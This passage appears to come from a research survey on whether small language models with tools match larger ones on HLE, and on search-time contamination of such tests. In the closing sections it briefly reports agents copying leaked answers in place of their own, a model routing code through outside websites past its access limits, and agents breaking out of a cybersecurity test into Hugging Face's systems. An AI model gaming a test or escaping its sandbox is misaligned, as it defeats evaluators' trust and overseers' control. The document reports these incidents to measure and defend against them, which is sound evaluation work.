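Dividing the work among several models also lets researchers enlarge one model at a time. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, split a search agent into three jobs. A planner breaks the question into simpler ones. A searcher looks up each of these in a copy of Wikipedia and returns a short report. A third model writes the final answer from the sub-questions and reports alone. This model is always the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, so any difference in the score comes from the planner or the searcher.

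The evaluation used 3,869 questions, most of which require linking several facts. The table below gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, one of three measures. One column compares planners, each paired with the same 1.7-billion-parameter searcher, and the other compares searchers, each paired with V4-Flash as the planner.

| Model | As planner | As searcher |
|---|---|---|
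| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 27.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 28.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 29.6% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 32.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 33.9% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284 billion | 39.2% | 41.8% |

Replacing the smallest model with the largest added 11.3 points when the model was the planner and 2.6 when it was the searcher. V4-Flash differs from the Qwen3 models in more than size, but the pattern also holds within the Qwen3 family, where a larger planner added 6.1 points and a larger searcher 1.3. Żywot and colleagues found a similar pattern on GAIA, where helpers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters gave almost identical scores when paired with an 8-billion-parameter planner that reasoned first.

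One task was to identify the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With V4-Flash as planner, the system looked up his father and then his father's mother. The 1.7-billion-parameter planner instead had the searcher look up his mother and then her parents, so the final answer was wrong even though every lookup succeeded.

The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter searcher's remaining weakness was mostly that it rarely tried a second search. It did so in only 11 of 6,348 tasks, while V4-Pro did so in about 40% of them. Training on selected runs, including V4-Pro's successful second searches, fixed this, and the small model then scored 41.8%, the same as V4-Flash in that role.

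This result is mixed for the hypothesis. A small model can find and read a page about as well as a large one, at least on Wikipedia, but a larger model is still better at working out what to look up, even when the question needs no specialist knowledge. A small agent working alone has to do both. Expert questions also require a basic grasp of the subject, so the planner's size may matter more for them, though Cai and colleagues didn't test any expert exams.

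### The MiroThinker series

*MiroThinker* (2025), a report from the company MiroMind, describes search agents at three sizes that can make up to 600 tool calls per question. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes a newer version at two sizes. Both report the agents' scores on the 2,158 text-only HLE questions, averaged over three runs. All the agents had tools.

The steps between the sizes are unequal, so it helps to express each difference per doubling of size:

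points per doubling = (S₂ − S₁) / log₂(p₂ / p₁)

Going from 8 to 30 billion parameters is 1.91 doublings, so a difference of 11.9 points comes to 6.2 points per doubling.

| Agent | Parameters | Base model | HLE with tools | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 8 billion | Qwen3 | 21.5% | |
| Version 1.0 | 30 billion | Qwen3, later reasoning version | 33.4% | 6.2 |
| Version 1.0 | 72 billion | Qwen2.5 | 37.7% | 3.4 |
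| Version 1.7 mini | 30 billion | Qwen3 | 36.4% | |
| Version 1.7 | 235 billion | Qwen3 | 42.9% | 2.2 |

The results for MiroThinker v1.0 don't show that size matters less and less once an agent has tools, because the agents were built on different kinds of base models. According to MiroMind's *MiroThinker v1.0 72B*, the 30-billion-parameter agent started from a version of Qwen3 trained specially for reasoning. That probably exaggerates its advantage over the 8-billion one. The 72-billion agent started from Qwen2.5, the previous generation, which probably hides part of the benefit of its size.

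The 30-billion-parameter base is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. It uses the least computation per token of the three models, yet it beat the 8-billion-parameter agent by 12 points. It may have done better because its parameters store more facts in total, or because its reasoning training was better.

The two version 1.7 agents are easier to compare, since MiroMind built both on Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models. Their difference of 2.2 points per doubling may still underestimate the effect of size, because the smaller agent received extra training signals from a stronger model.

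Training and harness can easily outweigh size at this scale. In MiroMind's own comparison, the 32-billion-parameter AFM scored 18.0% on HLE and the 30-billion-parameter Tongyi DeepResearch scored 32.9%. MiroThinker 1.7 mini, which is almost the same size, scored 36.4%. The range across these three agents is 18 points, wider than the 16-point gap between the 8-billion and 72-billion MiroThinkers. MiroMind also ran version 1.7 in a "heavy-duty" mode that checks individual steps and audits the whole chain of evidence before answering, which raised its score from 42.9% to 47.7%. That is about as much as two doublings of size would add at 2.2 points each.

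MiroMind doesn't report scores for any of these agents without tools, so we can't calculate how much tools helped them or how tools affected the gap between small and large models. Comparing across companies doesn't solve this. Version 1.7 mini, a 30-billion-parameter agent, scored 36.4% with tools. The V4-Pro preview, a model fifty times its size, scored nearly the same without tools (37.7%) but 48.2% with them.

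### Why tools add less to some models

Developers of the largest models often publish HLE scores both with and without tools. DeepSeek's descriptions of the V4 previews and the August release collect many of these pairs. The last column below shows the tool gain divided by the percentage of questions the model missed without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tool gain | Gain as share of misses |
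|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.4% | 54.0% | 17.6 | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.0% | 12.2 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.6% | 7.2 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.3% | 63.0% | 9.7 | 21% |

Models that do better without tools tend to gain less from them. Among Anthropic's models, the gain was 13.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for Fable 5. The scores reported for Fable 5.1, 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, would put its gain at 4.1 points.

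Part of the decline occurs because a model that misses fewer questions has less room to improve. Relative to the number of questions each model missed, Fable 5 gained about as much as Opus 4.6. The figures for Fable 5.1 would give only about 10%, so having less room to improve can't explain that drop.

The newer models may also have stored in their weights more of the facts that older ones had to look up, which would be the kind of substitution claim (c) describes. Or the remaining questions may be ones that search can't help with, because they need a long derivation or the answer key is wrong. Some of the exam's questions might also have been in a newer model's training data.

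Results for individual questions could separate these explanations, which total scores can't do. A developer could list the questions that Opus 4.6 answered correctly only with tools and check how many a newer model answers correctly without them. If it answers most of them, stored knowledge has probably replaced search on those questions.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish parameter counts for the models in these pairs, so we can't be sure that a smaller tool gain in a newer model is related to its size. The developers also use their own tools and harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 score within a point of each other without tools, but one gains 7.2 points with tools and the other gains 12.5.

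### DeepSeek's two sizes

DeepSeek does publish its model sizes, so its V4 models are the most useful pairs on HLE. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many parameters as V4-Flash. The table covers the summer releases and the preview versions, with the previews at two levels of reasoning effort. In each pair of scores, the first is without tools and the second is with them.

| Versions | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Size gap |
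|---|---|---|---|
| Previews, high effort | 29.4 / 40.3 | 34.5 / 44.7 | 5.1 / 4.4 |
| Previews, maximum effort | 34.8 / 45.1 | 37.7 / 48.2 | 2.9 / 3.1 |
| July and August releases | 37.8 / 51.5 | 42.7 / 60.0 | 4.9 / 8.5 |

Claim (b) holds in every row, since V4-Flash with tools always beats V4-Pro without them. Claim (c) has little support. For the previews, tools added 10.2 to 10.9 points to each model and barely changed the gap between them. For the later releases, tools widened the gap by 3.6 points. Size may not explain all of that increase, because the two later releases came two weeks apart and DeepSeek may have trained them somewhat differently.

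This result is surprising if the larger model's advantage lies in stored facts. Without tools, the preview of V4-Pro scored 57.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, against 34.1% for V4-Flash. It led by only 2 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 0.4 points on problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics contest. DeepSeek describes V4-Flash as comparable in reasoning when it has a larger thinking budget, and as slightly behind on pure knowledge and the most complex agent tasks. This pattern is close to what the "cognitive core" idea predicts for two models without tools.

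Search should then have helped V4-Flash more than V4-Pro on HLE, by supplying facts it lacked. One possible reason it didn't is that V4-Pro also searches better, as its 10-point lead on BrowseComp suggests. V4-Flash would gain more from each fact it found, but V4-Pro would find more facts, and the two effects could roughly cancel. HLE may also require different facts from those in SimpleQA-Verified, so that V4-Pro's greater knowledge gave it little advantage on the exam even without search.

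DeepSeek's next model, V4.1-Flash, may be the best case for the hypothesis, since it has half as many parameters as V4-Pro. DeepSeek (2026) announced it in September, reported that it beat V4-Pro, and began moving V4-Pro's users to it. According to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model, it scored 36.8% on HLE without tools at launch and 42.6% after an update in October, almost equal to V4-Pro's 42.7%. Its reported score with tools, 63.9%, would put it ahead of V4-Pro's 60.0%.

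V4.1-Flash is half the size of V4-Pro but still very large, with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a built-in memory, a table that the model consults using short sequences of tokens from its input. So DeepSeek added a large store to the weights rather than stripping the model down to a core that reasons and looks everything up. V4.1-Flash does need less computation per token, using 16 billion parameters for each token it writes, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro.

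The comparison also involves models from different generations. DeepSeek credits new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning for the improvement. The October update alone added 5.8 points to the closed-book score without changing the model's size, more than the 4.9-point gap between V4-Flash and V4-Pro over the summer. Measuring the effect of size under the newer training would require a larger model that had also received it, and DeepSeek had not yet released V4.1-Pro in September.

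## Counting the larger models behind a small agent's score

Developers usually describe an agent by the size of the model that directs the search. If much larger models helped train that model or work alongside it while it answers, the agent's score is weak evidence of what a small model can do, even when every figure in the paper is accurate.

### Four places to look

| Where the extra size enters | Signs in the method section | Control that removes it |
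|---|---|---|
| Larger models called as tools | A tool list with named language models, or terms such as "expert", "sub-agent" and "orchestrator" | Run the same small model with search and code only |
| Larger models that wrote the training data | "Teacher", "trajectories", "synthetic data" or "rejection sampling" | Train a copy without the larger model's examples, or test on kinds of question that the examples left out |
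| Larger models that summarise pages or pick the final answer | A "summary model" in the description of the page-reading tool, or a "selector", "judge" or "synthesis" step | Let the small model do these jobs, or try helpers of several sizes |
| Many parallel attempts | "Heavy" mode, "self-consistency", "best of N" or "pass@3" | Report the average single run, and give the larger model as many attempts |

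Some of the systems above had this kind of help, such as T1's 64 attempts and the larger model that summarised search results for Liu and colleagues' small agent. Cai and colleagues came closest to the third control by changing the sizes of the planner and the searcher separately.

### ToolOrchestra's 8-billion-parameter manager

Larger models are easiest to spot when they are called as tools. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter model, to assign work to other models and tools. Several of these researchers also wrote the NVIDIA paper on small models for agents. Orchestrator scored 37.1% on HLE, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code. The paper's summary for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference describes Orchestrator as a small "manager" that "punches well above its weight".

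During the test, the manager could call:

- GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) for general questions
- GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) to write code
- Qwen2.5-Math (72 billion and 7 billion) for mathematics
- a web search engine, a search of a local collection and a Python interpreter

So GPT-5, the model it beat, was one of its tools. Su and colleagues also tested several untrained models as managers, including Qwen3-8B, from which they built Orchestrator. These are their scores on HLE:

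| Manager | No tools | Search and code | Search, code and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 3.2% | 4.7% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 5.2% | 14.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7% | 19.8% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 23.4% | 35.1% | 21.2% |
| Orchestrator, 8 billion | not reported | not reported | 37.1% |

Search and code added 1.5 points to the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's score. Access to the other models added another 25.9, and training added a further 6.5. Even a manager that passed every question to GPT-5 and copied the reply would score about 23%, based on GPT-5's result without tools.

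The result does show that delegation is a skill a small model can learn. GPT-5 did much worse as a manager than working alone with search and code, because it passed too much of the work to GPT-5-mini. Orchestrator beat the untrained Qwen3-8B while calling GPT-5 about a quarter as often. Su and colleagues also replaced the other models with ones that Orchestrator had not used in training, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o but not GPT-5. Orchestrator then scored 22.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 as manager (17.8%) and the untrained Qwen3-8B (12.6%). Its ability to delegate carried over to the new models, but its score fell by 15 points.

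The result doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model can reason through HLE questions, because there is no control that gives Orchestrator only search and code. Claim (b), that a small model with tools equals a larger one without, is almost guaranteed here because the larger model is one of the tools. The table's only comparison within one model family is evidence against claim (c), that tools shrink the score gap between small and large models. With search and code alone, the gap between the two Qwen3 models grew from 2.0 points to 9.3.

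### X-Master and its sixteen runs

X-Master runs on a large model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528, but its developers measured how much of its score came from repeated attempts. *SciMaster* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reported that X-Master scored 32.1% on HLE in July 2025, the first score above 30%. The developers did no training. They prompted the model to search the web, read pages and calculate by writing Python code.

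X-Master is a single agent of this kind, and the full workflow, X-Masters, runs it sixteen times per question. Five solvers each write a solution, and five critics each correct one of them. Five rewriters each read all five corrected solutions and write a new one, and a selector picks the final answer.

| Stage | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without tools | 17.7% | |
| Solvers, with tools | 21.1% | 3.4 |
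| Critics | 25.0% | 3.9 |
| Rewriters | 30.6% | 5.6 |
| Selector | 32.1% | 1.5 |

Giving the model tools accounts for 3.4 of the 14.4 points, and the extra runs account for the other 11.0. The critics, rewriters and selector could also use the tools, so some of their gain may come from further searching. Chai and colleagues don't report testing the whole workflow without tools, which would show how much.

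One solver, one critic and one rewriter run in sequence scored 25.5%, hardly better than the 25.0% the critics reached, so rewriting seems to help mainly when the rewriter has several different solutions to compare.

Extra runs added 11 points, more than the 8.5 points by which V4-Pro led V4-Flash when both had tools. A small agent that makes sixteen attempts could therefore look as good as a much larger one that makes only one.

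### Distilling a whole agent

A larger model can also contribute before the small one answers any questions, by producing complete agent runs for the small one to learn from. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), who include the three researchers behind T1, studied this in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*. Their teacher, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, attempted 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2,000 problems from MATH. At each step, it wrote a thought and then Python code that either did a calculation or searched Wikipedia, and the harness returned the result.

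Kang and colleagues kept the runs that ended in a correct answer, about 2,000 in all. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to reproduce the teacher's thoughts and code, but not the returned results. They made two additions:

- The teacher solved fewer hard mathematics problems as an agent than when it reasoned in words. They therefore started each of its runs with the first step of its ordinary written reasoning.
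- When answering, the small model wrote eight versions of each step. The software discarded versions whose code failed and kept one whose result was the most common.

The table gives average scores on eight tests, four that require linking facts and four in mathematics. For comparison, Kang and colleagues distilled the teacher's written reasoning into small models that had no tools.

| Parameters | Distilled reasoning, no tools | Agent before distillation | Distilled agent | Distilled agent, eight versions per step |
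|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.6% | 1.8% | 19.9% | 21.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.2% | 7.9% | 29.1% | 30.5% |
| 3 billion | 27.7% | 21.2% | 34.4% | 36.6% |
| 7 billion | 33.5% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 42.6% |

Before distillation, the smallest models could barely work as agents, often because their code didn't run. Afterwards, each did at least as well as a model two to three times its size that had no tools. The 7-billion-parameter agent beat the teacher's 39.5% without tools, but not the teacher's 46.0% as an agent. This supports claim (b) but not claim (c). The gap between the largest and smallest students was 19.9 points without tools and 20.7 with everything included.

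One interpretation of what the students learned is that the small model now reasons by itself, because no larger model runs while it answers and it improved on tests it never trained on. On MuSiQue, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 6.4% with distilled reasoning and 13.0% as a distilled agent, without the eight versions per step.

The other interpretation is that the small model carries over the teacher's choices on familiar kinds of question. MuSiQue and two of the other new tests resemble HotpotQA, since all of them require linking facts from Wikipedia. On 200 olympiad-level problems, which are further from the training data, the 3-billion-parameter agent with all additions scored 7.0% and the version without tools scored 5.0%, a difference of four problems.

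In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, the task was to find who founded the city linked to the founder of geometry. A student model trained on runs that began with written reasoning named Euclid from memory, while one trained without that opening reasoning searched first. A 32-billion-parameter model can often rely on its memory for such a fact, but a 3-billion-parameter model that copies the habit will make more mistakes. Kang and colleagues write that agent distillation "does not directly improve" student models' "core reasoning abilities".

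A fair test would leave one kind of question out of the teacher's examples, then score the student on it. *The Bicameral Model* did this with one style of logic clue, and the model's score fell sharply. Together, these results suggest that routines such as searching again or running a calculation transfer fairly widely, while new kinds of inference transfer much less.

Someone choosing a model to run can ignore the teacher's size, because the small model no longer needs the teacher. A researcher who wants to know whether a few billion parameters can hold a reasoning skill can mostly ignore it too. But it matters a lot for the idea that small models could replace large ones, because someone would still have to build the large ones first.

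### Tongyi DeepResearch

Alibaba's search agent Tongyi DeepResearch combines three of the four kinds of help. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), by a team at the company's Tongyi Lab, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.3 billion for each token. Training had five stages:

1. The team started from the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had only learned to predict text.
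2. In "mid-training", the model continued to predict text, but most of it was now synthetic examples of an agent planning, reasoning and choosing its next step.
3. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate complete research runs.
4. In reinforcement learning, it attempted questions itself and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Software removed questions that it always or never solved, since it could learn nothing from them.
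5. The team averaged the weights of several variants of the model to make the final one.

Language models wrote nearly all the special training material. For some questions, software gathered linked facts from the web, selected a group of them, and made the question harder by describing things vaguely. One example identifies a regiment only through an unnamed commander, whose report on a mineral discovery led to a commemorative coin, and asks which regiment that unit was exchanged for in the 1930s.

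In *WebResearcher*, a related paper from the same laboratory, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how they made research-level training questions. A model writes a question from several documents, then uses search and code to make it harder. Another model tries to answer it without tools, and the question is discarded if that model succeeds. Otherwise the same model tries again with tools, and the question is normally kept only if the model now succeeds. The training data therefore consists mainly of questions that the model could answer only with tools, so training on them probably increases the tool gain directly.

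In the third stage, Tongyi DeepResearch imitated runs from "high-performing open-source models". The team doesn't name these models, but they were probably much larger than Tongyi DeepResearch. Two of the strong open models in the team's comparisons, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, have 671 billion and about a trillion parameters.

Even so, the student did more than copy. It scored 32.9% on HLE with tools, compared with 29.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 18.1% for Kimi K2. If those larger models were among its teachers, it outscored them, possibly because it learned only from their successful runs and then improved on those through reinforcement learning. Neither larger model had received the same training, so these scores don't show how well a large model would do with it.

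A second model also helps while the agent works. When the agent opens a web page, it states what it wants to find, and this summary model extracts the relevant text. In its instructions for running the agent, Tongyi Lab (2025) asks users to connect an outside model service for this job. It also recommends the ordinary mode for testing "the model's core intrinsic abilities", although that mode still uses the summary model. The team doesn't give the summary model's size. The summary model could have a large effect, given how well Liu and colleagues' small model did with condensed evidence.

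The 32.9% is the average of three runs, each with up to 128 tool calls, so it fairly represents a single run. "Heavy" mode raised the score to 38.3%. In this mode, several agents research the same question in parallel, and each writes a short report and an answer. A synthesis model then reads all the reports and writes the final answer. The team doesn't state how many agents it ran or which model did the synthesis. Qiao and colleagues used the same method to raise their own agent's score from 28.8% to 36.7%.

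At least one of Tongyi DeepResearch's three ordinary runs was correct on 45.9% of questions. A user couldn't obtain this "pass@3" score, because choosing the right run requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much a good way of choosing could add. If heavy mode used three agents, it gained 5.4 of the 13 points that perfect choosing would add.

Larger models can also make parallel attempts. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* describes "Heavy" versions of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 as well as of Tongyi DeepResearch. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, and the paper reports that adding a model to check candidate answers brought substantial gains for modest extra computation. Heavy-mode scores should therefore be compared only with other heavy-mode scores.

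The single-run score is much better evidence for small agents. One run of Tongyi's 30.5-billion-parameter model did slightly better than sixteen runs of DeepSeek-R1 in X-Masters, although the two teams used somewhat different sets of text-only questions. DeepSeek-R1 had no special training in tool use, so Tongyi's training in search seems to have made up for its much smaller size and far fewer attempts.

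### Adding up the size behind one score

ToolOrchestra is the easiest of these systems to account for because Su and colleagues report how often its manager called each tool. The call counts below are averages per task over HLE and two other tests, so the mix of calls on HLE alone may differ.

| Stage | Model | Work done | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Qwen3-8B | Starting point for the manager | 8 billion |
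| Training | Unnamed language models | Wrote about 4,000 practice tasks and removed those that models could not solve in eight attempts | Not given |
| Training | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and others | Served as tools during practice | 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, unpublished for GPT-5 |
| Training | GPT-5 | Judged whether answers matched the reference | Unpublished |
| Answering | Orchestrator | Directed up to 50 turns | 8 billion |
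| Answering | GPT-5 | 1.6 calls | Unpublished |
| Answering | GPT-5-mini | 1.7 calls | Unpublished |
| Answering | Qwen3-32B | 1.3 calls | 32 billion |
| Answering | Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math | 0.3 calls | 32 billion and 7 billion |
| Answering | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Matched queries to documents in 1.8 local searches | 8 billion |

The manager also made 0.7 web searches and ran code 0.8 times per task. A task from HLE or FRAMES (a test of linked facts) cost 9.2 cents on average, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5 with search and code, so delegation saved a lot of money. The untrained Qwen3-8B with search and code cost 1.3 cents, which suggests that most of the 9.2 cents paid for the other models.

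The models of known size that worked on the answers have 87 billion parameters in total, and the advertised 8 billion is about 9% of that. The total excludes GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which received two thirds of the manager's calls to other language models.

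## Checking whether the agent found or already knew the answer

ToolOrchestra's score came largely from GPT-5's answers, but an agent with no larger model behind it can also get credit for reasoning it didn't do. In the invented run on the hummingbird question, the model found two descriptions, matched them and counted the tendons. It would have earned the same mark if a search had returned a copy of HLE and it had taken the official answer from it, or if it had recalled the number from its weights and searched only to confirm it.

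Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds the test's own questions or answers on the web during the test, as when it copies a leaked answer. Blocking websites doesn't prevent an agent from recalling an answer and then confirming it, because that involves no leak.

### Copies of the exam on the web

The first study of these leaks, *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), came from Scale AI, one of the two organisations that built HLE. The study tested three search agents from Perplexity, whose service lets a tester block websites or exclude recent pages. It counted a question as contaminated if any web address the agent retrieved contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test. HLE's organisers restrict access to the official copy on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets, but other users had reposted the questions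 and answers there without restrictions.

Each agent found copies of about 3.4% of HLE questions. The share was about 1% on SimpleQA's short factual questions and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In one run, an agent worked out its own answer to an HLE question, then found a different answer in a reposted copy and gave that one instead.

The agents scored much higher on the contaminated HLE questions than on the rest, by about 20 points for Sonar Deep Research. That comparison is weak evidence because the contaminated questions might be easier, so Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which difficulty can't explain because the questions were identical. The rerun also revealed an effect on GPQA for Sonar Deep Research that the first comparison had hidden.

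If the 15% means percentage points, these leaks added only about half a point to the score on the whole exam (3.4% of 15). Search as a whole added far more, roughly tripling Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE.

Leaks on other websites could add to that half point. To check, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages published before each test's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search. The filter probably removed copies or discussions of the tests, but it may also have removed ordinary new research. It also relies on publication dates, which many pages lack, so the drop in scores is only a rough guide to the total leak.

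GPQA scores hardly changed in any condition, including the one without search. Qwen3's GPQA scores also didn't improve with tools, so GPQA is a poor test of what search adds.

### Three grades of leak

A matching web address doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer, and many leaks are on sites other than Hugging Face. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three grades of leak and builds a detector for each. Most of its tests use Tongyi DeepResearch because it records every query and page. Some of the researchers work at the Alibaba laboratory that made the agent.

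| Grade | What the agent retrieves | How the detector works |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | An address that suggests the test or a site hosting exam questions | Matches the address against a list of names and words |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording but not its answer | Measures the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and the official answer | Asks DeepSeek V4 Pro whether the page repeats the question at length and gives the answer with it |

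Wang and colleagues checked only the third detector against human judgement. On MedQA, which consists of questions from US medical licensing exams, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real. On 160 questions in the same style from Medbullets, all the leaks it reported were real, and it caught 83% of the leaks that people had found. The Medbullets results rest on few cases, since the detector reported only ten such leaks in the whole Medbullets set.

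The address detector is much looser. Its list includes all of GitHub and words such as "test" and "question", so it could easily flag an ordinary page about a blood test. The table shows how often it fired and how often the agent found an explicit answer. The last two columns give the agent's accuracy.

| Test | Questions | Suspicious address | Explicit answer | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
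| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 30% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

MedMCQA has by far the most leaks. Its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and many exam-preparation websites reproduce them with answers. Newer tests such as MedXpertQA have many fewer leaks.

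Finding explicit answers greatly improved the agent's accuracy. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time just after. The 79% would probably be higher if websites kept the options in their original order, because reordered options sometimes led the agent to pick the wrong letter at first. When only a suspicious web address appeared, the share of correct provisional answers fell afterward on all six tests.

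Wang and colleagues also estimated that a leaked explicit answer multiplied the agent's chance of reaching a correct answer at each step of its search by 2.2 to 8.9, depending on the test. The highest figure, for HLE, comes from only five leaks. On four tests, agents that had found the question's wording were 2.5 to 6.7 times more likely to go on to find the answer. A reviewer could therefore treat a page that repeats the question as an early warning.

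### How much of the search gain on HLE survives

The paper's main result is that contamination can inflate scores by "up to 4%". That figure comes from the 149 HLE questions, a subset from which reviewers had removed faulty items. The percentages convert to whole questions as follows:

| Condition | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the agent | 19 of 149 | 12.75% |
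| Tongyi DeepResearch without search | 23 of 149 | 15.44% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch with search | 37 of 149 | 24.83% |
| With search, no suspicious address appeared | 16 of 77 | 20.78% |
| With search, a suspicious address appeared | 21 of 72 | 29.17% |

Tongyi's training in search added 2.7 points even with search switched off, and turning search on added another 9.4. Alibaba's report left out the 9.4-point gain, which supports claim (a), that tools raise a small model's score.

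The 4% is the score on all the questions minus the score on those with no suspicious address (24.83 − 20.78 = 4.05 points). This difference measures inflation only if the two groups of questions are equally hard, so that the agent would also have scored 20.78% on the other 72 if nothing had leaked. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, but their other results give good reason to doubt it. On MedMCQA, where the agent found explicit answers to a quarter of the questions, the same subtraction gives −2.9 points, as if the leaks had lowered the score. A likely reason is that the agent searches longer on hard questions and so finds more addresses, some of which match the list.

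A more direct check is to count the questions where the agent found an explicit answer. There were three on HLE, and it got all three right. Without those answers it would have scored at least 34 of 149, or 22.8%, so these leaks added at most 2.0 points. Most of the other "extra" correct answers are on questions where only an address looked suspicious, so the agent had no answer to copy.

| Treatment of leaks | Score with search | Gain from search | Share of gain left |
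|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 24.8% | 9.4 | 100% |
| Mark the three leaked answers wrong | 22.8% | 7.4 | 79% |
| Keep only questions with no suspicious address | 20.8% | 5.3 | 57% |

The middle row is probably the most accurate. The last row compares a search score on 77 questions with a score without search on all 149, which again assumes the two sets are equally hard. The detector may have missed a leak or two, especially where a page paraphrased the question, because the judge model accepts only long verbatim matches. Still, most of the gain from search on these questions seems genuine, although it amounts to only 14 questions.

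Leaks probably matter more on MedMCQA. The agent answered 481 of the 507 leaked questions correctly. If its accuracy on them would otherwise have matched its accuracy without search, the leaks account for about 5 of the 15 points that search added. They account for more if those questions were harder than average.

### Defences and their limits

*Blocklists* stop the agent from opening pages known to carry the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes the one used for HLE, whose more than 70 entries include Hugging Face and several of its mirrors, web archives, a translation service that can display blocked pages, code-search tools, the published paper on HLE, X-Master's project page and individual social media posts. A blocklist covers only known leaks, and it can't stop an agent from reaching a blocked page through a service missing from the list. In internal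 tests, Anthropic also found that a model able to open any address it wrote could run its own code through outside websites. Anthropic now restricts the model to addresses that have appeared in its search results or on pages it has fetched.

The tests' own safeguards help less. Developers put a marker string in HLE and GPQA so that others could filter the questions out of training data, but Han and colleagues found reposted copies with the string removed.

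*Transcript review* checks for leaks after the run. Anthropic has another model, Claude Opus 5, read every transcript and flag those that seem to use answers from HLE-specific sources, and it marks the confirmed cases as wrong. This rule is strict, since the model might have answered some of those questions unaided. If 3% of Fable 5.1's runs had contained a leak, as in Han and colleagues' study, it would lose almost 2 points it could have earned unaided, because it answers 61% of HLE correctly without tools. That is a large loss compared with its 4.1-point gain from tools. Anthropic doesn't report how many answers it re-marked. Rerunning those questions with the source blocked would take more compute but wouldn't introduce this bias.

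*Sealed document collections* replace the web with a fixed library, so every agent searches the same pages. Wang and colleagues recommend them, but one of their own results shows that a collection is safe only if someone has checked it for the material the test came from. Valyu, a commercial agent that searches curated sources, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts in one of those sources, it found leaks for 65 or 78 of 100 questions (the paper gives both figures).

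Isolating the agent during a test can also fail. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safety settings for that test, and this one incident is no reason to expect the same from a small search agent.

*Private questions* are the usual defense against leaks of every kind, and HLE has a private set. Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping questions private blocks only one of five routes by which a model can get an answer without the ability being tested. This keeps the question itself out of the training data. The model may still have learned from the document behind the question, from news of an outcome it is asked to predict, or from many questions built to the same pattern. It may also find the answer during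 the test. The question writer can't rule this out for someone else's run, because it depends on what the run allowed and what the agent did.

Private questions also have to stay private while a company's model answers them. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning test on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules would have let the company keep the questions.

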